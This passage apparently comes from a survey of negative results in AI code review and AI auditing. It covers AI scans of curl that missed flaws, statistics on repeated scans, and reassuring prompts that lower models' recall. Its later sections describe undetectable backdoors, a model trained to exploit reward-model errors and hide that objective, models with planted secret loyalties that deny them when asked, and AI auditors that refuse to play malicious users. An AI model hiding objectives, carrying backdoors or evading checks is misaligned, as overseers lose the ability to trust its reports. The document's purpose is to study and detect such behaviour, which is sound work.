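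An ordinary program can at least check that the model fills in the template. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model submits its findings one at a time and a program decides whether to record them. The program rejects a verdict if a required analysis is missing, and does not let the model approve a patch if the record includes a failing test. Each analysis must cite a file and line. The program checks that the line exists, but not that it supports what the model wrote about it.

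He and colleagues also tested Ugare and Chandra's approach on newer patches. The task was harder, because the reviewer had to predict whether a single patch would pass its tests without seeing a correct one. These are the accuracies for two models on 128 patches, half of them bad:

| Model | No template | Template | Template enforced by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 69.5% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
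| GLM-5 | 54.7% | 53.1% | 63.0% |

The enforced version used a redesigned template, so enforcement alone may not explain the gain for GLM-5. For Opus 4.8, He and colleagues claim no effect. On a second set of 200 patches, the original template raised Opus 4.8's accuracy from 65.5% to 69.0%. The results without enforcement come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

Organising the evidence can also make an AI reviewer more likely to reject work without making its judgements more accurate. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers a structured summary of each patch, its requirements and what might be missing, none of which had been independently checked. On a set of 32 patches and other submissions, GPT-4.1 with these summaries caught 91% of the defective ones but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

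One of their examples shows what such reviewers have to find. A Django search option was supposed to reject any value other than True or False. An AI agent added a test and a check that the value is in the list (True, False). But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through.

When Guo and colleagues added the results of the projects' official tests, five of six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches. Two of them made no mistakes on 122 new cases. These results are a best case because the same tests had determined the correct answers. When automatically generated tests and error checks replaced the official tests, the review process caught 76% of defects and rejected 66% of good patches.

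### Translating the argument into logic

In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) check the argument itself. One model compares two pieces of code and explains its answer. Another model call translates the relevant code into simple facts, such as "the value of a on line 1 reaches line 6" or "line 6 runs only if c is true". A logic program then tests whether these facts imply that the two pieces of code leave every relevant variable with the same value.

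In one case, the first piece of code called the function `has_value` and the second called `IsEmpty`. The model's argument was that these are opposites by convention, so the two pieces were equivalent. But the functions were not exact opposites. The logic program does not use naming conventions and treats any two functions as different unless the facts connect them, so it rejected the answer.

Sistla and colleagues tested the method on 20 questions and report that it caught six of the model's eight wrong judgements. It also rejected three of the 12 correct ones:

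| Model's answer | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Equivalent" | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| "Different" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All six errors it caught were false claims of equivalence. The three correct answers it rejected were also claims of equivalence, so it rejected half of the true ones. In one case, a programmer had replaced a `switch` statement with a series of `if` statements that did the same thing, but the facts were not detailed enough to show it.

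This kind of failure is better for someone worried about false negative answers, since all three "equivalent" answers that passed were true. But three is a very small sample, and a checker that rejected every claim of equivalence would have caught the same six errors. Sistla and colleagues also picked the questions by hand, and chose 15 of them because the method could represent their code.

A larger problem is that a model supplies the facts. The logic program checks that the conclusion follows from them, but nothing checks that they describe the real code. Sistla and colleagues leave that check to future work. If the translation wrongly stated that both pieces of code call `has_value`, the logic program could accept the false answer. *VulnSAGE* (2026), a system for reviewing security warnings, checks some of a model's premises against the program's structure but still relies on the model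 for what the code means.

### Equivalence proofs about the code itself

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, close this gap for two small programming languages. The model divides two programs into matching parts and states what is true before and after each part. A checker tests these statements against the programs and the rules of the language, using the SMT solver cvc5. It also checks that the parts fit together.

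Two versions of a graphics program show why a correct answer is not enough. Both process a row of pixels in a loop and reset x and y to zero between pixels, one at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered that the versions were equivalent, but wrongly argued that x and y always have the same values in both versions when the loop returns to its starting point. In a sample run, x is 0 in one version and 5 in the other at that point. When Opus had to write a proof for the checker, it described the program state between pixels correctly.

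Five models each attempted 200 pairs of equivalent programs. They gave the right answer 90.6% of the time, but the checker accepted only 56.4% of their first proofs. After the models revised their proofs using its error messages, the checker accepted about 80%. For Opus 5.5, the share rose from 54.5% to 97.5%.

All the pairs were equivalent, so a model could have scored 100% by always answering "equivalent" without reading them, though it could not have produced the proofs that way. The models also misjudged some individual steps, accepting 27 of 411 claims that the solver had refuted.

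Models could leave some steps for the solver to confirm, and two models left most of each program to it. The solver's checks are bounded, so a proof that relies on the solver for a loop does not cover every possible run. Extending the method to a language such as Python would require formal rules for far more features and for the libraries that programs use.

### Leaving the verdict to a program analyser

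Static analysers, tools that examine code without running it, produce many false warnings, and developers increasingly use AI models to dismiss them. Each dismissal is a negative answer, because it means no run of the program can cause the reported error. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model prepares the analysis, but a separate analyser called Eva makes the decision.

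One of their examples is an overflow in an Android driver that both an AI filter and human reviewers had missed. The code checks that a 64-bit value is no greater than 16, shortens it to 32 bits, and uses the result to limit a loop over an array with 16 entries. The number -(2^32 - 17) passes the check because it is negative, but shortening turns it into 17, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

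Eva can find this error because it tracks every value a variable might have, but analysing a whole driver that precisely takes too long. The model therefore writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up only the relevant code and its inputs. If Eva proves that the error cannot occur in the harness, the system dismisses the warning.

The model can still hide a bug by writing the wrong harness. If the harness restricts the input to between 0 and 16, Eva will correctly find no overflow, but the real driver has no such restriction. The system therefore requires inputs to cover their full range and checks that the analysis reaches the suspicious line by the reported route. These checks catch common mistakes, but they do not prove that the harness matches the real code, and they rely on the model not trying to evade them.

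Li and colleagues tested the system on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which pointed to real bugs. Depending on the model, it dismissed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms and none of the real bugs. With only 40 bugs in the test, the true miss rate could still be a few per cent.

When GPT-5.5 made the decisions itself, overall accuracy was 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher, because it dismissed more false alarms. But it also dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs.

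## AI vulnerability scans that report nothing found

When an AI reviewer dismisses a warning, it gives a negative answer about one place in a program. A vulnerability scan's negative answer covers far more code, because readers tend to assume that whatever the scan doesn't mention is safe. That assumption is usually hard to check, but there is now some evidence about how well it held for a May 2026 scan of the open-source program curl, because people kept finding flaws in the same code for months afterwards.

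curl transfers data over the internet, and other programs can do the same through its library, libcurl. It has more than 20 billion installations. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations would get access at first. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what happened when someone with access ran the model on curl and sent the project a report.

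### The May report

The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team examined them for several hours and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not classified as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false alarms.

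The negative answer was "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found." A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Examples include overflows and use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it.

This answer came with a method note and a coverage list. According to the note, AI subagents read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked every candidate finding against the source code. The scan also looked for vulnerabilities similar to those in curl's public list of past ones. The coverage list included HTTP versions 1 to 3, FTP at "full depth", every authentication mechanism, and the verification code for each of the TLS (encryption) libraries that curl can use.

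### Flaws that were already in the code

curl publishes the first and last release that each vulnerability affects. curl released version 8.20.0 on 29 April, a week before the report arrived, and version 8.21.0 followed on 24 June. A flaw that affects both releases was therefore in the code in May. At least four memory-safety flaws published since then meet this test, according to curl's list of serious vulnerabilities, curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) and curl's detailed records.

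| Flaw | Severity | Releases affected | Entry in the May coverage list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free in HTTP/2 uploads | High | 8.12.0 to 8.22.0 | HTTP versions 1 to 3 |
| Use-after-free in HTTP/2 server push | Low | 7.44.0 to 8.21.0 | HTTP versions 1 to 3 |
| Use-after-free following a failed FTP listing | Low | 7.21.0 to 8.22.0 | FTP at "full depth" |
| Read past the end of a buffer with GnuTLS | Low | 7.86.0 to 8.22.0 | Unclear |

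The HTTP/2 upload flaw is the first that curl has rated high severity since October 2023. That flaw and the next two are in areas on the coverage list.

It is less clear whether the fourth flaw falls within the list. GnuTLS is one of the TLS libraries, but the list mentions only verification, and this flaw is in sending data. After a blocked send, GnuTLS can report that it sent more bytes than curl gave it. curl then reads past the end of its buffer and may send the server whatever is there. The record credits "Luna with Claude" and Anthropic with finding the flaw, so a Claude model apparently helped find a flaw that the Mythos scan had not reported.

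Version 8.21.0 fixed three more memory-safety flaws. Two were uses after free. curl's *CVE-2026-8925* (2026) describes the third, which could make curl release the same memory twice during authentication. The scanned code probably contained these flaws too, but Stenberg's post identifies it only as a recent commit (a saved state of the source), so someone may have fixed them between the release of 8.20.0 and the scan.

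In mid-November, curl's version table listed 46 published vulnerabilities of all kinds in 8.20.0. The project had published 18 of them along with version 8.21.0, which Stenberg described in *Release presentation* as a record for one release. One of the 18 was presumably the scan's own finding. The other 28 were published later, so nearly all of them must have been in the code in May. If we count only these 28 and the scan's own finding, the scan identified about one vulnerability in 29. Its true recall on this set may be higher, because the 28 may include some bugs it classified as harmless. Many of these flaws are also minor, and several teams needed months to find them.

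### What an outsider could check

The positive findings in the May report were easy to check because each described a specific problem that the maintainers could look for in the code. Some supporting claims could be checked too. Stenberg counted 176,000 non-blank lines, which is close to the scan's 178,000. Anyone can also look up the defences the report cites to explain its result, such as curl's limits on buffer size.

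An outsider could not tell how carefully a subagent had read a file, which possible flaws it had considered, or why it had rejected them. An entry such as "http/1/2/3" names a subject but contains no claim about the code that a reader could test. The method note describes how the main session rechecked candidate findings. This reduces false alarms, but the session had no comparable way to catch a flaw that no subagent had noticed. The templates in the last section at least required the reviewer to state a reason for each test.

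Most people could not repeat the scan either. Access to Mythos was limited, Stenberg did not name the person who ran the scan, and the full report became public only on 2 July.

That left refutation, which requires someone to find a flaw. One of the flaws fixed in 8.21.0 shows how convincing this can be. As curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) explains, a program triggers it by doing three things in order:

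1. It tells libcurl that some HTTP/2 transfers depend on others.
2. It resets the connection's settings, and libcurl releases the memory that describes these dependencies.
3. It closes the connection, and libcurl tries to use that memory again.

Valgrind, a tool that monitors memory use, reports an error when it runs a program that makes these calls. The calls are a witness for the flaw, and OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-10536* credits its discovery to Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research.

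### Later searches of curl

In early June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the work produced 22 issues, and the project treated one as a confirmed vulnerability.

In the autumn, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects. On 5 November it sent curl 45 vulnerability reports, rating one medium and the rest low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

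| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

The five confirmed flaws are weak evidence about the May scan, because Stenberg's post doesn't give the releases they affect and the service may use a different model. But the verdicts show how much depends on the definition of a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently tightened their criteria for low severity and now classed many unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing. A scanner using the new standard could have left out 36 of those problems and still correctly reported no vulnerability there.

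### Running the same scan twice

When a scan finds nothing, a natural response is to run it again. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* tests how much this helps, using 50 publicly known vulnerabilities and 50 language models. Each model examined each vulnerability ten times, for a total of 25,000 runs. The strongest model would find an average of 26.7 of the 50 vulnerabilities in a single pass. For at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more, repeated scans with that model would cost $41, while scans with a combination of cheap models would cost less than $1.

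These numbers don't apply to ordinary code, because the study selected only vulnerabilities that models find on some runs and miss on others. This selection can make a single run look less reliable than it is on easy flaws. It also makes repeated runs look more effective, because it excludes flaws that models never find.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom*, ran 24 combinations of model and supporting software, twice each, on a real program whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. They did not choose the flaws in advance. After review, they had 265 distinct security flaws. For each combination, the number of flaws that both runs found, divided by the number that at least one run found, was between 0.35 and 0.83.

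At an overlap of 0.35, two runs that together find 20 flaws have seven in common, so an average run finds 13.5 of the 20, or 68%. At 0.83, an average run finds about 91%. But these are percentages of what two runs of the same model find together. The best pair of runs found only 60.4% of the 265 flaws, and nobody knows how many more the program contains.

A model that gives the same result every time can also be wrong every time. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. They used five prompts and ran each one three times. Google's Gemini 3.1 was the most consistent, with the same result in all three runs for 95% of the combinations of plugin and prompt, while the two Qwen models were consistent only half the time. Gemini also had the most combinations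 in which every run missed the vulnerability.

### Why repetition helps less than it seems

Suppose a scanner finds the average flaw on 50% of its runs. If every flaw has this detection rate and the runs are independent, the chance that five runs all miss a flaw is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five runs that find nothing would then be fairly good evidence that there is no flaw.

A scanner can also average 50% by always finding the same half of the flaws and never finding the other half. Five runs then miss half the flaws, just as one run does.

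Real scanners are probably somewhere in between. A standard way to model this is to draw each flaw's detection rate from a beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Beta(0.5, 0.5) has an average of 50% but is highest at the two ends, so about a fifth of flaws have a detection rate below 10% and another fifth above 90%.

The first run still misses half the flaws. But those are mostly the ones that are hard to find, so the second run misses 75% of them, the third misses 83% of what is left, the fourth 87.5% and the fifth 90%. Together, the five runs miss about 25% of all the flaws, eight times as many as they would if every flaw were equally likely to be found.

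| Number of runs | Missed by all, equal rates | Missed by all, Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |

If five runs have missed a flaw, the sixth has only an 8% chance of finding it. A user therefore learns less from each successive run that finds nothing.

Beta(0.5, 0.5) is only an illustration, but the *Silent Failures* study found a milder version of the same effect. Repeated runs varied more than independent runs should, with an estimated κ of about 6.8. If κ has its usual meaning, where smaller values mean that rates vary more, a flaw with an average detection rate of 50% would be missed by all five runs about 8% of the time. The study excluded flaws that models never find, so the effect could be larger on ordinary code.

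### Flaws that every model misses

Using several models helps when they have different weaknesses. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 95 vulnerabilities that the company AISLE had discovered with AI, some of them in curl. Ten small or inexpensive models each made four passes over the relevant files. On average, one pass found 68% of what the same model found in four.

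Four passes by the strongest model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities. One pass by each of the four leading models would find 68 on average. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70, at about half the cost of the strongest model's four passes.

But when the models also received a short summary of the code's security context, all 40 passes together still missed 11 vulnerabilities. Nine of these were in C, the language curl is written in. The typical model found 31% of the vulnerabilities in C after four passes, compared with 81% of those in JavaScript.

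The test was also easier than scanning a whole program. The models were told which files to examine, and the set included only vulnerabilities that an AI system had already found.

Neef and colleagues found an extreme case of a shared blind spot. One plugin let an attacker store a malicious script in a web page, and all six models missed this flaw with every prompt in every run, for a total of 90 reports. In 36 of these, the prompt named the type of vulnerability to look for. If each report had had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, the probability of all 90 missing it would be about 1 in 10^27.

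### Planting flaws to measure recall

To judge how much to trust a scan that finds nothing, testers can plant known flaws in a copy of the program and count how many the scanner finds, a method called fault seeding. If the scanner finds 16 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated recall is 80%. Researchers test audits of AI models in a similar way, by planting hidden flaws in the models.

The recall estimate makes it easier to interpret a scan that reports nothing. Suppose a program seemed equally likely to have one serious flaw or none before the scan. If the scanner reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to about 17% at 80% recall, but only to about 38% at 40% recall.

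Twenty planted flaws give only a rough estimate of recall. Even if they are representative, finding 16 is consistent with a recall anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The larger problem is that they may not be representative. Fault seeding assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones and that the scanner cannot recognise them as planted.

The first assumption is doubtful for a program like curl. AI tools used before the Mythos scan had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, and Stenberg notes that those tools had many easier bugs to find. People and tools have repeatedly missed the flaws that remain. A newly planted overflow has not been through those earlier searches, so recall on planted flaws will probably overstate recall on the real ones.

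Reintroducing flaws that developers have fixed would be more realistic, but the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. The May scan of curl also used the project's own list of past vulnerabilities to search for variants, so it would have had a large advantage in finding these flaws.

Planting several flaws close together can also distort the result. *MultiVulnBench*, whose test files contain up to nine vulnerabilities, describes a count bias that appears as the number of vulnerabilities in a file grows. A tester who wants to know how well the AI finds isolated flaws should spread the planted ones out.

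### Estimating the total from two scans

Capture-recapture, a method for counting animals, needs no planted flaws. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one scan finds 10 flaws, a second finds 8, and 4 appear in both. The second scan found 4 of the first scan's 10 flaws, which suggests a recall of 40%. If its 8 flaws are 40% of the total, there are 20 in all. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the scans found 14 different flaws, so about 6 remain undetected.

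With such small numbers, one flaw more or less makes a large difference. An overlap of 3 would give an estimate of about 27, and an overlap of 5 would give 16. The method also depends on several assumptions:

- Every reported flaw is real, and the user can tell when two reports describe the same one.
- The code doesn't change between scans.
- Finding a flaw in one scan doesn't make the other scan more or less likely to find it.
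- Within each scan, all flaws are equally easy to find.

AI scans often violate the last assumption, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 10 easy flaws and 20 that the scanner can never find. If two scans each find five of the easy flaws, they will have 2.5 in common on average. The formula then gives 5 × 5 / 2.5 = 10, which leaves out the other 20. If detection rates vary across flaws as Beta(0.5, 0.5), the formula gives about two thirds of the true number, so an estimate of 20 would mean there are about 30.

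The estimate can also be too high. If one scanner is good at finding memory errors and the other at finding leaked passwords, they will have few findings in common, which raises the estimate. False alarms also raise it when the two scanners report different ones. Anyone using the May scan of curl for this calculation would first have had to remove four of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

Two scans that find nothing give no estimate, since the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0. A program with no flaws would give the same result as one with a hundred flaws that neither scanner can find. Fault seeding still works, because it counts how many of the planted flaws a scan finds.

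### Telling a model that the code is safe

All these estimates assume that a scanner's recall stays the same from one use to the next, but it can depend on what the model is told about the code beforehand. The May report on curl opened with a note that curl is among the most thoroughly audited C programs and that finding anything in its most heavily used code was "unlikely". There is no evidence that this expectation caused the scan to miss anything, but experiments show that such statements can affect recall.

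Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, gave four models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files. The instructions stayed the same, but one version of the prompt described the code neutrally and another stated firmly that it did not contain a particular type of vulnerability. The table gives results for the vulnerable files, first with the neutral prompt and then with the reassuring one.

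| Model | Called vulnerable | Actual flaw identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% → 4% | 31% → 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% → 9% | 20% → 5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% → 54% | 33% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% → 79% | 41% → 37% |

The first column makes the effect look larger than it was. With the neutral prompt, the models also called between 68% and 97% of the repaired files vulnerable, so many of their correct verdicts reflected little more than a tendency to answer "yes". The second column comes from a manual comparison with the actual repairs. By that measure, the reassurance made two models much worse at finding the flaws, while the other two each found them in about nine fewer of the 247 files.

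When the prompt merely hinted that the code was secure, the share of flaws Claude 3.5 Haiku identified fell from 20% to 7%. All four models are now old, and their successors may react differently.

### Trusting an all-clear from another tool

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) studied newer models and more specific claims. The models reviewed single C and C++ functions together with notes from a program analyser. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. One false assurance cited line 12 as a check on a number, but line 12 only returned an error code.

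The true notes hardly improved accuracy. False assurances reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 to 19 percentage points in five of the 11 model configurations, compared with true notes about the same operations. The other six showed no statistically clear loss. False alarms did not clearly reduce accuracy in any configuration, and sometimes increased it. With deepseek-chat, the share of repaired functions correctly called safe rose from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the check after the alarm and found it.

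The written answers suggest why assurances do more harm. deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked it to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could usually recognize a false assurance, but often didn't verify assurances unless asked. Liu and Gao acknowledge that part of the difference may also come from the task. The model can refute an alarm by finding a check in the code, which is easier than establishing that there is none, as it must to refute an assurance.

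Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims initially raised accuracy by 18 points, but on new functions the gain was only 8 points and could have been chance. A separate verification step did better. One model call checked each note against the code, and a second reviewed the function with the refuted notes marked as wrong. On 141 new vulnerable functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could also have been chance.

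If a second scanner is given the first one's "nothing found" report, it may check the same places less carefully. A second "nothing found" then adds less evidence than it would from a scan run without that report.

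## Audits of AI models that find no hidden flaw

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads curl's source code. Verifiers can prove some narrow negative claims about fairly small neural networks, such as "no small change to this photo alters how the model classifies it". "This model has no hidden aim" is a much broader claim, and nobody has specified it precisely enough for a prover to use.

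### Interval bounds for two neurons

A neural network passes numbers through units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 0 if the result is negative. Suppose a tiny network decides whether a photo shows a stop sign, using only the photo's brightness, x:

- The first neuron outputs 2x - 4, or 0 if that is negative.
- The second neuron outputs x, or 0 if that is negative.
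- The score is 4 plus the first output minus the second. A positive score means "stop sign".

For a photo with x = 3, the neurons output 2 and 3, so the score is 3. To check whether changing the brightness by up to 0.5 could alter the verdict, a verifier can calculate with the whole range from 2.5 to 3.5 at once, since nobody can test every value in it. The first neuron's output must lie between 1 and 3, and the second's between 2.5 and 3.5. The score is therefore at least 4 + 1 - 3.5 = 1.5, so no such change alters the verdict.

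If the brightness can change by up to 2, the same method fails:

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 to 6 | 1 to 5 | -1 to 9 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 7 |

The -1 in the first row comes from combining an output of 0 from the first neuron, which requires x to be at most 2, with an output of 5 from the second, which requires x to be 5. No photo produces both, and the true score never falls below 2. Splitting the range in half gives a positive lower bound in each half. The last two rows are a small certificate, because a reader can recalculate them and confirm that together they cover every x from 1 to 5.

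The best verifiers use tighter bounds but split problems in a similar way. Many of them split on whether a neuron's output is zero, so each neuron can double the number of cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons, so in the worst case there are 2^300 combinations, as many as there are rows in the truth table for 300 variables.

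### False proofs from leading verifiers

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether verifiers are sound, using 26 small networks trained to misclassify particular inputs but classify the surrounding ones correctly. Strong automated attacks failed to find 206 of these planted errors. A verifier that reports that no error exists near one of them has a bug.

Three of the four verifiers tested gave such false proofs. Two of these, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, were wrong about the same two networks because both verifiers used the same library. The networks contained a layer that averages blocks of numbers, and the library calculated bounds for this layer as if the blocks always fit together without gaps or overlaps. When they didn't, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

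The third, the 2023 version of Marabou, gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 errors planted in three networks. Its developers suspected a problem with an external optimisation program, but the exact cause remains unknown. In that year's VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, Marabou reported proofs for every question in one group. No other entrant could refute any of them, but they later turned out to be unsound.

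VNN-COMP has since added planted errors of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every question in the SoundnessBench group had a counterexample. For most other questions, a "no counterexample" answer counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026, tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

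Under this rule, a tool called SobolBox got credit for 204 negative answers, although it doesn't prove them. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme results, and may report that no counterexample exists if it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

Two researchers used Claude Code to write the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It reported 1,947 proofs that no counterexample exists, 35 fewer than the winner, α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

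### Proofs for networks, and their size

The verifier Marabou can produce a certificate for a negative answer. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate as a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, with a list of Farkas multipliers for each final case. As with the SMT certificates, the checker only has to multiply and add.

Even this simple arithmetic can go wrong if the checker rounds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes exact fractions instead. Another group has built a checker and proved it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first such checker for neural networks.

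Most users still have to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs in the competition a "longer term goal". Even a certificate that is correct for exact arithmetic might not hold for the network in use, because computers round numbers. An input very close to the boundary between two verdicts can get different verdicts on different machines.

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to about 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and the organisers asked only 18 questions about it. Tools attempted a network of that size, but this does not mean they could prove much about it. Even on six smaller image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, the tool α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. For one of the six, it ran out of time on 14% of the questions.

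Language models are hard to verify both because of their scale and because it is hard to state precisely what to check. The competition's questions usually concern a precisely defined range of inputs, such as all images within a certain distance of a given one. A language model's hidden aim might appear only in a particular kind of conversation, and an auditor would have to define both the aim and those conversations mathematically.

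### Backdoors that an auditor cannot detect

A backdoor is a secret way to make a model give a chosen answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Suppose a company trains a model that approves or rejects loans for a bank. The company secretly adds a program that checks digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The program treats some of the less important digits in each application as a message and others as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its decision. The company can then get any rejected application approved by changing a few digits.

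A bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions has no practical way to find this backdoor. It would have to find an application with a valid signature, which amounts to forging a signature. This construction works for any model if signatures are secure. But an auditor who can inspect the model's internals might notice the signature checker.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple training methods that choose random features and then learn only how to combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed method and uses the prescribed data, but secretly draws the features from a distribution with a hidden pattern. In one version, distinguishing these features from random ones would require solving "continuous learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers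 believe is infeasible to solve.

This also limits verifiers. No sound verifier can prove that a backdoored network is safe against changes that include the trigger. If a fast, sound verifier could prove this for the matching honest network, its results would show which network had the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. So such a verifier can almost never prove the honest network safe either.

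The second result covers only particular training methods. It doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a large language model, or that ordinary backdoors are hard to find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how a user can, in some cases, avoid a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The idea is easiest to see in a toy example with remainders after division by 101.

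Suppose the correct answer for each whole number x from 0 to 100 is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101. A backdoored model is right except at x = 40, where it returns 7 instead of 19. A user who wants the answer for 40 draws a random number, say 25, and queries the model at 40 + 25 = 65 and at 25. The model returns 94 and 75, and their difference is the correct answer, 19.

This works because the correct answer for 65 is the sum of the answers for 40 and 25, up to a multiple of 101. Each question on its own is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the chance that either one is 40 is about 2%. The user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

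The published methods work only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear or polynomial function. Loan repayment probably follows no such pattern, and nobody knows of one for what a language model should write.

### Teams searching for a planted objective

Auditors of language models mostly look for flaws by experiment. Anthropic tested how well this works in a 2025 exercise, described by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

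Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The three successful teams could search the training data, which included the invented documents about reward models. Outside auditors of commercial models rarely have such access. Teams in an auditing game can also expect that there is something to find, so they have a reason to keep looking.

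Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. A single agent found the objective in 13% of its runs, and combining the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. If an auditor first thought a hidden objective was 50% likely, one run that found nothing would lower that estimate only to about 47%, by the same arithmetic as for planted bugs. If the combined runs found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 37%.

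### Does a planted flaw resemble a natural one?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter users, some oppose AI regulation, and others are secretly loyal to a particular country. None of them discloses its planted behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with a choice of tools, and the most effective tools use other models to generate varied prompts.

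The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour. Stronger training against confessing made detection harder still. Auditors therefore have no single detection rate to apply to a natural flaw, which may have developed in some other way.

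Planted flaws could be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually add them in a short period of extra training that may leave recognisable traces. They could also be harder to find, because researchers train the model to hide them, while a natural flaw may not be hidden at all. Researchers can't settle this by comparing how often auditors find each kind, because nobody knows how many natural flaws auditors miss.

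An automated audit can also miss a flaw because the AI auditor doesn't test for it adequately. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), AI auditors sometimes refuse to play a malicious user who wants help with something catastrophic, or play the part too badly to get harmful results. The tested system then appears safer than it is.

### When the model suspects a test

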